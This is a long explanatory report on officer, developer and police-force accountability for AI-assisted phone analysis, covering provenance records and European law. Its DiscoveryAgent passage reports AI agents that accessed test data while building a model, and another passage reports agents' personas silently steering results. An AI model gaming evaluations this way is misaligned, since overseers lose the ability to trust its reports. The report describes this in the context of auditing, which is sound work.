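| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The physicians' rating of 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint in the article, which gives 60.07.)

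In all six comparisons, participants rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Four of the differences are statistically significant, although all six are under one point. Following the AI therefore seems to give a doctor some protection. That protection is limited when the advice is unusual, because the doctor has to depart from either the AI or ordinary practice. Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting such advice.

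These are all judgments by people reading short stories. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that such judgments concern perceived accountability, not legal liability. None of the experiments involved police officers.

### Following the machine for protection

If people who overrule machines are judged more harshly, officers would have a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong. Fischer and colleagues report that some officers do this. They liken it to "defensive decision making", in which people knowingly pick a worse option to protect themselves, and attribute it mostly to pressure from superiors.

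Their only source for this is an article on defensive decisions in public administration. Police forces are part of public administration, so the article makes the claim plausible, but it is not evidence that officers follow software they disagree with. The medical experiments show that overruling a machine can attract blame, but it is still conjecture that professionals expect this blame or change their decisions because of it.

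It is a reasonable conjecture, though. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often improves decisions but can make them worse when people try to anticipate what someone else wants. Suppose the software flags Jonas, but Martin thinks Jonas is a genuine collector. If Martin leaves him out and Jonas turns out to be a forger, the record will show that Martin ignored a warning. If Martin names Jonas and Jonas turns out to be innocent, Martin can point to the flag. Martin therefore has a reason to name Jonas to protect himself, even though Jonas would be safer if Martin followed his own judgment.

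Fischer and colleagues think that visual analytics reduces this pressure because an analyst no longer has to accept or reject a finished answer, and the system's explanations can help him question the inputs he gave it. They did not test this. Interactive software may also encourage a different defensive habit, in which an officer leaves every setting alone because he would have to answer for any threshold he changed. He could then say that he used the software as supplied. He would give up most of his agency without ever following advice he disagreed with.

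### Does having to answer make people more careful?

Sharing work may make analysts check less carefully, which would weaken one possible reason for exposing them to blame. *Check the box!* (2023), on personnel selection, describes a diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with colleagues or an automated system.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors among people using an imperfect automated aid. Students did simulated flight tasks with the aid, and some expected to have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed, or for keeping the aircraft on target, did not bring the same benefit.

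Accountability may help professionals less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots may already feel accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that an employer can produce the same effect by demanding accountability.

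Other experiments are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors when their automated aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, studied 40 people in a task where neither the person nor the AI was in charge of the other, which is closer to joint analysis. People shared more resources when held accountable, but this is weak evidence of whether they would catch a misread message. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins observes that researchers have mostly studied accountability between people, and considers it unclear how much of their work applies to automation.

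The safest lesson for a police force is to tell Martin before he starts that he will have to explain how he checked his findings, and to judge him on accuracy. Judging him on the number of phones he finishes would probably undo the benefit. These experiments give no reason to think blaming him afterwards for faults he could not have found would make him more careful.

### What falls on developers

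Manual reading needs no developer, but someone has to build and test the model for a fully automated system. For visual analytics, developers must also build displays that people can understand, controls that work as expected, and previews of what a correction will change. If 50 police forces retrain the same product, Molly's firm may have to support 50 different models, and a fault that one force reports may not occur in the others.

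In *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research*, Correll (2018) proposes three groups of duties for people who design visualizations. He worked in the research division of Tableau, which makes visualization software.

- "Make the invisible visible": designers should show the labour behind the data, the uncertainty in the results, and who might suffer harm. For Molly, this could mean displaying how often the model misses coded language as well as how confident it is in each score.
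- "Collect data with empathy": they should encourage the use of less data, remind viewers that the data describe people, and obscure details where necessary to protect privacy. AutoCommAnalyzer could, for example, keep Sarah's pictures hidden unless Martin has a reason to open them.
- "Challenge structures of power": they should help people understand and contest decisions that affect them, use their skills on behalf of groups with few resources, and resist unethical uses of their work. Jonas would then be entitled to an explanation that he could follow without training in statistics.

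Correll admits that these duties can conflict with other aims. Showing more uncertainty makes a display harder to read, so Molly may add to Martin's workload by fulfilling one of her duties. Collecting less data protects Sarah but could remove the context that would clear Jonas. Correll mentions deliberate delay or sabotage as ways to resist unethical projects, but warns that this may breach a designer's professional and legal duties. Secretly sabotaging police software would also be hard to reconcile with the openness he wants from designers.

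Correll also points out that software that finds patterns automatically helps people with little time or expertise, but can lead them to false conclusions. Restricting what they can do would prevent some of these mistakes but also reduce their agency. He leaves it to designers to balance guidance and agency.

Fischer and colleagues want developers like Molly to design explanations and put considerable effort into training officers to use the software effectively and critically. During training, officers should also learn from one another and tell the firm where the software fails. Fischer and colleagues suggest practical challenges in which officers compete, and online forums for discussing the system's limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends that users meet qualification standards and that developers and vendors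 invest in explaining their systems clearly.

The work continues after the sale. Fischer and colleagues call for regular reviews, which should pay particular attention to protected groups. A firm would need its customers' help to carry them out, because the police hold the retrained models and the case files. Neither Correll nor Fischer and colleagues estimate what these duties would cost.

### Staff, time and supervision

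The police force decides whether anyone has time for this work. Suppose it examines 500 phones a year, each like Chris's, and an officer works 1,600 hours a year. On the invented figures used earlier, manual reading would need 69 full-time officers, interactive analysis about 1.7, and sign-off on a finished list about 0.5. If a force buys interactive software but budgets for only half an officer, its staff will have time only to read the 300 messages and sign off on them. The force also has to pay for training, reviews and record-keeping.

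The choice of workflow affects how exposed officers are to blame, as well as how long they take. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology experiments, told Radiology Business that such findings help hospitals weigh the benefits and drawbacks of buying an AI product or directing doctors to follow a certain workflow. A police force faces the same decision. If it wants officers to overrule the software when they have good reason, it could promise in writing not to punish them for well-documented disagreements that turn out to be mistaken.

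Fischer et al. also warn that too much supervision can create a "culture of control" in which long-serving officers feel deprived of their agency, and they want the system to protect officers' identities when colleagues and managers compare their labels. They expect new software to favour younger officers who are good with computers, which may leave experienced investigators feeling marginalised, and they want systems that use those investigators' knowledge.

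Experienced officers could settle disagreements about labels and help write the training material. Dr. D could review a sample of finished cases and ask Martin for his reasons, instead of requiring him to get approval for every threshold change. Martin would still have to justify his work but would keep the authority to do it.

The table sets out what each party takes on under the three arrangements, with manual reading for comparison.

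| | Manual reading | System decides alone | Sign-off | Interactive analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's work | Reads everything | None | Reads and approves a finished list | Reads selected messages, teaches the model and checks how it changed |
| Analyst's exposure | Answers for what he misses or misreads | None for the individual case | Answers for a list he could not shape | Answers for his settings, labels and conclusions, and may take blame for the model's faults |
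| Developer's work | None | Builds, tests and maintains a model | Also builds a screen for approval | Also builds previews and explanations, tests many settings, trains users and supports retrained models |
| Developer's exposure | None | Answers for the model, with no analyst to blame | Answers for the model, but can point to the officer's approval | Answers for the model, display and explanations, but can point to the analyst's changes |
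| Deployer's work | Employs many readers | Tests the system and monitors its results | Also employs a few people to approve lists | Also trains analysts, gives them more time per case and reviews retrained models |
| Deployer's exposure | Answers for its staff | Answers for letting results take effect unchecked | Answers for whether officers had time and authority to object | Answers for training, time and supervision |

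## Records of the analysis as a basis for accountability

Martin has to answer for his settings, labels and conclusions, but he testifies weeks later and will not remember them all. A provenance record could fill the gaps in his memory, because it stores the history of the data, settings, software versions and actions that led to his finding. Fischer and colleagues point out that the more an analyst can do with a system, the more steps he takes and the harder they are to explain afterwards.

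### What a record contains

Ragan, Endert and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*, reviewed 50 papers and distinguished five types of provenance. For the seized phone, they would cover:

- Data: the exact messages Martin loaded and any changes to them. This type includes the software and model versions and the random seeds, which are starting numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable.
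- Visualization: the views he saw, which the system can store as images or as the settings needed to redraw them.
- Interaction: his searches, clicks, threshold changes and undone steps, and the labels he gave the model.
- Insight: his hypotheses and findings, such as the idea that "stamps" is a code word.
- Rationale: his reasons for taking each step and drawing each conclusion.

A program can log data, views and interactions by itself. It can't observe Martin's insights and reasons, so he has to write them down or someone has to infer them later.

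A record can be too detailed to be useful. Ragan and colleagues give the extreme example of recording the cursor's position every millisecond, which would add 18 million entries to the record of a five-hour analysis. They also describe Glass Box, a system that logged everything analysts did on their computers. It captured the events, but making sense of the logs remained an unsolved problem. A court would learn more from a much shorter record of searches, opened chats, settings and labels.

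Even a detailed record can leave out something important. In *When Provenance Aids and Complicates Reproducibility Judgments*, Koop (2023) imagines a user who reruns the code published with a chart and its data, but gets a different-looking chart because his computer has different, unrecorded defaults for colours, fonts and axis limits. Different fonts rarely matter, but if a police system hides weak connections by default, and the default varies, Carlos could appear on one computer and not on another. Koop also describes two charts that look the same at a casual glance although one lacks a data point. An expert who reruns Martin's analysis should therefore compare the underlying data as well as the pictures.

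### Why a graph suits exploration better than a list

A chronological list of steps does not show which earlier step each one came from. Suppose Martin reads Sarah's chat, decides that she is not involved, returns to the opening view and opens a different chat. In the list, the second chat comes straight after Sarah's, as if one had led to the other. Ordinary undo is worse, because it usually deletes the abandoned steps as soon as the user does something new.

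In a branching graph, each step points back to the step it continued from. When Martin returns to an earlier view, he starts a new branch, and the abandoned one stays in the record. Branches can also rejoin, since a finding may draw on several of them. This structure is called a directed acyclic graph because every link has a direction and no chain of links leads back to where it began.

VisTrails, one of the first visualization tools designed around such records, lets scientists return to an earlier version of an analysis and branch off from there. Fischer and colleagues sketch a similar display for police work. Three of the nine steps it shows belong to dead ends.

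### How a record reveals tampering

Fischer and colleagues say that time-stamps, hashes and digital signatures can make a record tamper-proof, but they do not explain how. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different one. To protect a sequence of steps, the system uses each step's hash to compute the next:

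hash of step n = H(content of step n + hash of step n − 1)

H is the hash function, and a step that joins two branches uses the hashes of both. If someone changes the threshold in step 1 from 0.8 to 0.5, the stored hash for step 1 no longer matches. If they replace that hash with a new one, the hash for step 2 no longer matches, and so on to the last step.

Someone who controls the whole record could replace every hash. The force can guard against this by sending the latest hash each day to an outside body, such as the court. An independent time-stamping service can also certify that a hash existed at a particular time.

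A digital signature links an entry to a person. Martin signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is his and that nobody has altered the entry since.

These techniques reveal later changes but do not prevent them, and they do not ensure that the original record was accurate or complete. A colleague may have used Martin's login, or Martin may have tried something on another computer that kept no record.

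### A graph of Martin's analysis

The table shows what a record might contain if Martin had used a system like HyperMatrix. Some of the details are invented. The second column gives the links of the graph.

| Step | Continues from | What the system logs | Martin's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Loads 40,000 messages into version 4.1. Threshold 0.8, 300 messages flagged | None |
| 2 | 1 | Opens Sarah's chat at "package" and "hospital" | Is she a courier? |
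| 3 | 2 | Opens 85 more of her messages, then returns to step 1 | Parcel and broken ankle. Not involved |
| 4 | 1 | Opens a chat with large sums next to "stamps" | Too expensive for postage. Certificates? |
| 5 | 4 | Labels 12 messages as relevant and accepts the retrained model. Carlos's message rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | None |
| 6 | 4 | Searches all chats for "stamps" and opens those with Carlos and Big E | None |
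| 7 | 5 and 6 | Exports a report naming Carlos and Eggert | Register: Carlos once shared a flat with Chris. Only one Eggert at Big E's address |

Judge Muller can establish from this graph that Martin investigated Sarah first, dropped her after opening her messages, and never changed the threshold. The graph also shows how much the case against Carlos depends on the retrained model. If Martin chose his labels badly, step 5 is unreliable. But step 6, an ordinary text search that did not use the scores, also led to Carlos's chat, so Carlos would still be in the report if an expert deleted step 5.

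The judge can't tell from the graph whether Martin read the messages he opened. The system also didn't log his search of the national register, which he ran in another program. The judge would have to rely on Martin's note or ask for the register's own log.

Fischer and colleagues say that a judge will want to be sure that Martin explored all viable hypotheses. He tested the hypothesis that Sarah was a courier and rejected it. No step tests whether Carlos sells genuine stamps, for instance by searching his chats for albums or auctions. Martin may have overlooked this possibility, or he may have ruled it out in his head while reading.

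The record doesn't include hypotheses that nobody considered, so the judge will notice the missing test only if someone thinks of the hypothesis. This is a good reason to let the defence examine the record, since Carlos's lawyer has the strongest motive to look for an innocent explanation.

### Actions without reasons

An analyst's actions give some clues to their reasoning. *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis* (2018) describes a study by Dou and colleagues in which financial analysts used a visual analytics system to detect wire fraud. The researchers examined the logs by hand and recovered the analysts' strategies, methods and findings.

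However, Ragan and colleagues report from their own experience that an analyst's reasons are easiest to infer when the steps follow a normal sequence. Notes matter most for unexpected steps, and a court is likely to ask about those in particular.

Explaining every click would distract Martin, so the system could prompt him for a note only when he abandons a line of inquiry, changes a threshold, retrains the model or names a suspect. By that standard, his record is incomplete, because he gave no reason for step 5, which may have changed the scores of thousands of messages. A note written at the time is better evidence than his memory in court, but it is still his own account, and he knows that a judge may read it.

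### Privacy and surveillance

A record detailed enough to hold Martin to account also puts him under surveillance. His superiors could use it to count how many messages he opens per hour, or how many of his ideas produce no results. The record also keeps data on people who have nothing to do with the crime. Steps 2 and 3 record that police read Sarah's chat, and an exact rerun of the analysis requires the chat itself. Retraining the original model would also require Alf's and Bert's texts.

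Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that designing a system for privacy can limit accountability. They think people have to negotiate which matters more in each context, and they offer no general rule.

One compromise would be to delete Sarah's chat once the case is over and keep only the hashes of her messages. If someone later produced a copy, an expert could confirm it was genuine, but without a copy, nobody could rerun the full analysis. Hashes could still reveal a short message, such as "see you at eight", to someone who guessed it, computed its hash and found a match. The system can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each message before computing the hash, provided the force keeps the numbers safe.

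An independent office could protect Martin by holding the detailed record and opening it only when someone challenges a finding. Dr. D would then see summaries rather than every click.

Surveillance can also make the record less accurate. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that people who expect a record to count against them have reason to use private tools instead of systems that keep logs. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were often reluctant to discuss their use of AI with colleagues because it might seem lazy or careless. An officer could similarly test doubtful ideas on his own laptop, so that the official graph contained only the ideas that worked.

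Officers may accept a record more readily if it helps them during the analysis. *Utilizing Provenance as an Attribute for Visual Data Analysis* (2025) reports that many participants in a study of the ProvenanceLens system displayed the history of their own analysis in the charts, for example as colour, to track their progress and avoid revisiting the same points.

### When software agents take the steps

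If a software agent carries out some of the steps, each entry in the record has to identify who acted, because software can search and filter just as a person can. W3C PROV, a widely used standard for provenance records, allows for this by describing a history in terms of data, activities and the agents responsible for them, who may be people or programs.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to agents built on language models. The system stores each prompt and response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much responses vary. It links these to the tools the agent used and the results the agent produced.

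With such a record, a user can find out which data led to a decision and which later results that decision affected. If an agent misunderstood "stamps" early on, police could identify every later finding that depended on the mistake. The record has to include the language model's responses, since the model may respond differently when someone repeats the prompt.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on metal 3D printing, where an agent's decision about one layer influences its decision about the next. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, is better evidence that a record can link these events than that people will use the record to find errors.

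The record should also include the agent's instructions and the alternatives it discarded. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents' personas led them to different results. AI reviewers received a structured summary of each analysis, including its outcome, sample restrictions and statistical model, and found analyses from both personas acceptable at similar rates. Even a full description of the chosen method may therefore not reveal that the agent's instructions influenced the choice. Lee and colleagues also want the record to document which specifications, tools and programmed rules shaped each decision, so that a reviewer can check whether the agent kept to its designer's limits.

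An agent can record a reason for every step, but the entries can be wrong. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs the evidence for its judgments. Two people checked 120 of its review points and the 172 log entries behind them. More of the failures came from misreading the paper than from drawing conclusions that the log did not support. The system sometimes took a number from the wrong row or column of a table, or added an explanation that was not in the paper. A police reviewer should therefore check an agent's log against the original messages, as well as checking its conclusions against the log.

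### Findings that nobody stands behind

Even a complete and accurate record can't make anyone accountable for a finding. Suppose Martin believes that Carlos leads The Medics, while a fellow officer believes that Eggert does. A software agent combines their notes into a report stating that Carlos and Eggert lead the group together. An expert can separate the contributions because the record contains both sets of notes and everything the agent did, but neither officer believed the combined claim.

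In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) use the term "contribution dissolution" for the blurring of attribution, originality and accountability when agents take part in shared work. They argue that a person becomes accountable for a contribution when others can recognise it as her judgment, respond to it and hold her answerable. A log can show that Martin prompted an agent and accepted its text, but not whether he could defend that text if challenged.

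Zindulka and colleagues found that people often forget whether they or an AI system produced something, especially when they have combined their own work with the AI's. If Martin never knew which ideas were his, asking him later will not reveal them.

*Nobody Did This* proposes a workshop, planned for October 2026, that includes an exercise on the limits of records. Groups will receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of everything the agents did. From these, they will try to work out who had the central idea, whose position won when two people disagreed, which contributions were lost, and who should be accountable if the main claim is wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues expect the log to provide no definitive answers. Because they will create the materials themselves, the exercise can illustrate their argument but not test it. A log that stored each person's position before an agent merged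 them would probably show whose position won.

Lee and colleagues suggest showing a merged finding beside the contributions it combines, so that participants can question and approve it. They do not know whether this would improve accountability. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which a particular person has to understand a judgment, endorse it and take responsibility for its consequences. Ye developed the proposal from cases such as peer review, in which a reviewer may submit AI-written criticisms that she herself could not defend.

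The decision to name a suspect is an obvious checkpoint in Martin's work. If he only has to tick a box, the checkpoint becomes another form of sign-off. Dr. D could instead question him about the evidence before police search anyone's home, much as Judge Muller questions him in court. If Martin can't defend the claim that Carlos and Eggert lead the group together, it should not go into the report.

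### Do records help people find errors?

Reviewers often miss errors when they see only a finished product. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two trials of scientific peer review. In one, the 203 reviewers missed about two-thirds of the ten major errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the conclusions were unsupported by the results. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors.

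The most encouraging evidence that a record may help comes from an AI system for scientific research. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save every request, result and version of their code. A separate AI auditor can search this record, answer a scientist's questions about it and reproduce earlier results. In one project, auditing revealed that the agents had accessed the test data while developing a model, which is like seeing the exam questions in advance. The researchers found the round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed the loophole and repeated the affected work.

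Queen and colleagues also inserted errors into research and asked people to review it. Reviewers who could use the auditor reported inserted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and code. But they had both an AI assistant and a detailed record, so measuring the record's contribution would require another group with an equally capable assistant and no record. The researchers were also testing their own system.

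AI auditors have weaknesses that a better record may not fix. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. An auditor might notice that Martin used an outdated model but miss that Carlos could be a stamp collector. Adding auditors may help less than expected, because models tend to make the same mistakes. One panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

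The closest test in visual analytics concerns people who take over an unfinished analysis. This is realistic because many analysts work in teams, according to *Analytic Provenance in Practice* (Madanagopal, Ragan and Benjamin, 2019), an interview study on national security. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies* (2022), Block, Esmaeili and colleagues gave 36 students half an hour to continue another analyst's investigation of fictional arms dealers. The investigation involved 103 documents, and the earlier analyst had reached a partly correct conclusion.

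All the students received the earlier analyst's notes. A third of them also saw an overview of which countries' documents he had examined, and another third saw a history of his searches and highlights. One of the researchers scored the students' written conclusions, partly on whether they recognised the earlier analyst's errors. The scores did not differ systematically between the groups.

This is weak evidence that records do not help, because the students had little experience of analysis and Block and colleagues concede that their measures were too crude to capture meaningful differences. They did find that students with the history spent more of their time on documents the earlier analyst had already opened than students with only the notes. That could hinder a reviewer looking for something Martin missed, such as a chat he never opened.

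Neither experiment examined whether a record helps people decide who is responsible for an error. Researchers could test this with the search of Jonas's flat. All participants would hear that Martin had tested his threshold and that the software later flagged an innocent man, but only half would receive the provenance record. The record would show that AI-Tech Corp had changed the model after Martin's test without notifying him. If the record helps, participants who received it should blame Martin less and the firm more for the flag, while still holding him responsible for naming Jonas without checking whether he collected stamps.

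## How the law divides responsibility

European law regulates police software mainly through the organisations that make and use it. Few of its rules address an individual officer like Martin directly, but the law still influences how much time and authority he gets, what records he leaves, and who pays if his report sends police to the wrong flat.

### Decisions that no person takes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

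Police investigations fall under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR. Its Article 11, which *Automated individual decision-making* (2020) reproduces, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Such decisions are allowed only if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, presumably because a suspect is rarely free to refuse.

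Both provisions place duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For Chris's phone, the controller is the police force. If the force let its software request the search of Jonas's flat by itself, the force would need a law that allowed this and gave Jonas a way to have a person intervene. Martin would have no part in the decision, and AI-Tech Corp would not be the controller if it had only sold the software.

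It is harder to classify a decision that an officer approves after a glance.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it would not disclose how it weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret.

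SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the involvement of people at the bank did not help SCHUFA.

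The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give, and SCHUFA would have no duty to give it.

An officer's approval may therefore not be enough for a decision to count as human. Suppose an officer with 12 seconds for each message approves the whole list, and his colleagues search the home of everyone on it. The scores would determine whose homes they search, much as SCHUFA's scores determined who got a loan. A court could conclude that the police had made automated decisions without legal authority.

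This is an argument by analogy, because the judgment interprets the GDPR rather than the Law Enforcement Directive, although the two use similar wording. The court also did not say how closely someone has to follow a score before the score counts as the decision. A high approval rate proves little either way, so the force would be in a much better position if it could show that the officer had read the messages and had the power to reject them.

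Martin's own work is easier to defend because he read the chats and checked the register, and either step could have changed his report.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a test for token approval into legislation. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and made similar changes to the rules for police. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, requires anyone applying this test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person).

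This is clearer than the EU wording, which leaves courts to work out whether a decision with a token human step is still "solely" automated. But the act sets no minimum for time, training or authority, which are all among Wagner's criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The UK is also more permissive than the EU once a decision counts as solely automated. Police may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, such as telling the person and letting her contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life, which a phone like Chris's is almost certain to contain. Police can also omit the safeguards if they would prejudice an investigation, provided that police reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon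 as reasonably practicable. The analyst may then see the decision only after it has taken effect.

The same act removed the requirement for British police logs to include the reason someone consulted or disclosed personal data. The Law Enforcement Directive requires logs that make it possible to establish that reason. Ragan and colleagues' research suggests that the change is a loss, because reasons are the hardest thing for an investigator to reconstruct from a log of actions.

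### Which police tools are high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act lists five police uses that put a system in this category:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- acting as a polygraph or similar tool;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
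- profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and a firm cannot take its product off the high-risk list by keeping a person involved. Visual analytics therefore gets no automatic exemption for giving the analyst more agency. Once a system is high-risk, the EU AI Act requires human oversight, among other things.

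A system used for a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if its task is minor, such as indexing files before the assessment begins. One of the European Commission's examples is a program that tags financial documents which someone will later check as evidence. Ranking material or labeling it "useful" or "less useful" is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions.

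In the case of the seized phone, the law could oddly put stricter rules on HyperMatrix than on a classifier, even though HyperMatrix gives the analyst more ways to find and correct mistakes. A classifier that only scores messages for relevance may not fit any of the five uses, since it doesn't evaluate people or the reliability of evidence. If so, none of the high-risk duties would apply to it, even though it could hide Carlos's message from everyone. But if police use HyperMatrix's scores for each person to pick out suspects, that looks like profiling, which would make the system high-risk.

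That reading may change, because the guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

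### What the AI Act asks of each party

The act calls the developer a "provider". Under Article 12, AI-Tech Corp would have to build a high-risk system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The requirements for their content are much less specific than the provenance graph of Martin's analysis. The article prescribes particular entries, such as the identity of the people who verified a result, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

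Article 14 requires the firm to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A preview like HyperMatrix's would help the firm comply. But a developer can formally satisfy much of this with warnings and an override button. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what oversight rules require, and this criticism applies to the people who have to use those warnings and that button.

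*Article 14* goes further for remote biometric identification, requiring two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The rule never requires a second person for message analysis.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The police force has to:

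- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them;
- take measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions for use;
- monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk, and suspend its use;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties could help Martin. If Molly's manual requires officers to verify every flag, the force has to organise the work so that they can. An officer who has 12 seconds per message and is not allowed to reject the list lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, and this would be the force's breach rather than his. But the article does not give him a personal right to more time, and it lets the force decide how to organise its resources.

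Six months is also a short time in criminal justice, where an appeal or a compensation claim by Jonas could easily come later. The force would need its own rule for keeping logs until such proceedings end, and Martin would benefit from that rule if the logs support his account.

In an interactive system, Martin's labels change the model, which may affect who is responsible for it. Under the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Changes that the provider planned and documented in its initial assessment do not count as substantial, so Molly's firm can specify in that assessment how officers may retrain the model. If the force goes beyond those limits, it may have to do the testing and documentation that would otherwise be Molly's job.

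Enforcement against the police may be weak. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The act usually requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but for police the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. That directive allows states to delay or restrict such information to protect an investigation. Jonas might not find out that software was involved until he challenged the search.

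### Later deadlines

The duties of providers and deployers are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including police work. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as certain medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Dr. D bought a high-risk version of AutoCommAnalyzer today, and AI-Tech Corp never significantly redesigned it, Martin could use it for almost four years before the act required the force to give him training and authority.

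The amendment also softened a rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. A police force could probably meet the new duty by offering a course, even if some officers still misunderstood the scores.

### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

National constitutions can also limit what the police do with data, whoever makes the final decision. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down two police powers to analyse data automatically, one in Hesse and one in Hamburg. It explains why in its press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*. Hamburg had not yet used its power, but Hesse's police used theirs thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform that links separate police databases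 and lets officers search across them. The American company Palantir supplied the software, according to Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023).

The court accepted that automated analysis can be justified, since police have to deal with growing amounts of data in many formats. But it found that such analysis can interfere with a person's rights by using data for a purpose other than the one police collected it for, or by combining data to generate new knowledge about the person, which may come close to a full profile. For example, a witness's phone number in one file may reveal little until software connects it to a car, an address and several suspects in other files.

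The method of analysis therefore affects how serious the interference is. The interference is more serious when the software can reveal more about people's lives, when errors or discrimination are more likely, and when it is harder to trace how the software made its links. A search for an exact name is easy to check, but a self-learning system that looks for statistical anomalies can draw innocent people into an investigation for reasons that an officer may be unable to reconstruct.

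The two laws put almost no limits on the data or the methods, and even permitted self-learning systems and predictions about how dangerous individuals were. The court judged the laws by what they allowed, so the states could not defend them by saying that the police did not yet have such technology. For powers this broad, the court required at least an "identifiable danger" to particularly important interests, such as life or liberty. Both laws instead allowed analysis as a precaution against future serious crimes.

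Both laws also required a case-by-case assessment before any analysis, but this requirement was too vague to restrict when police could use the software, so the court still ruled against them. The court therefore did not treat an officer's judgment as a substitute for limits set by parliament.

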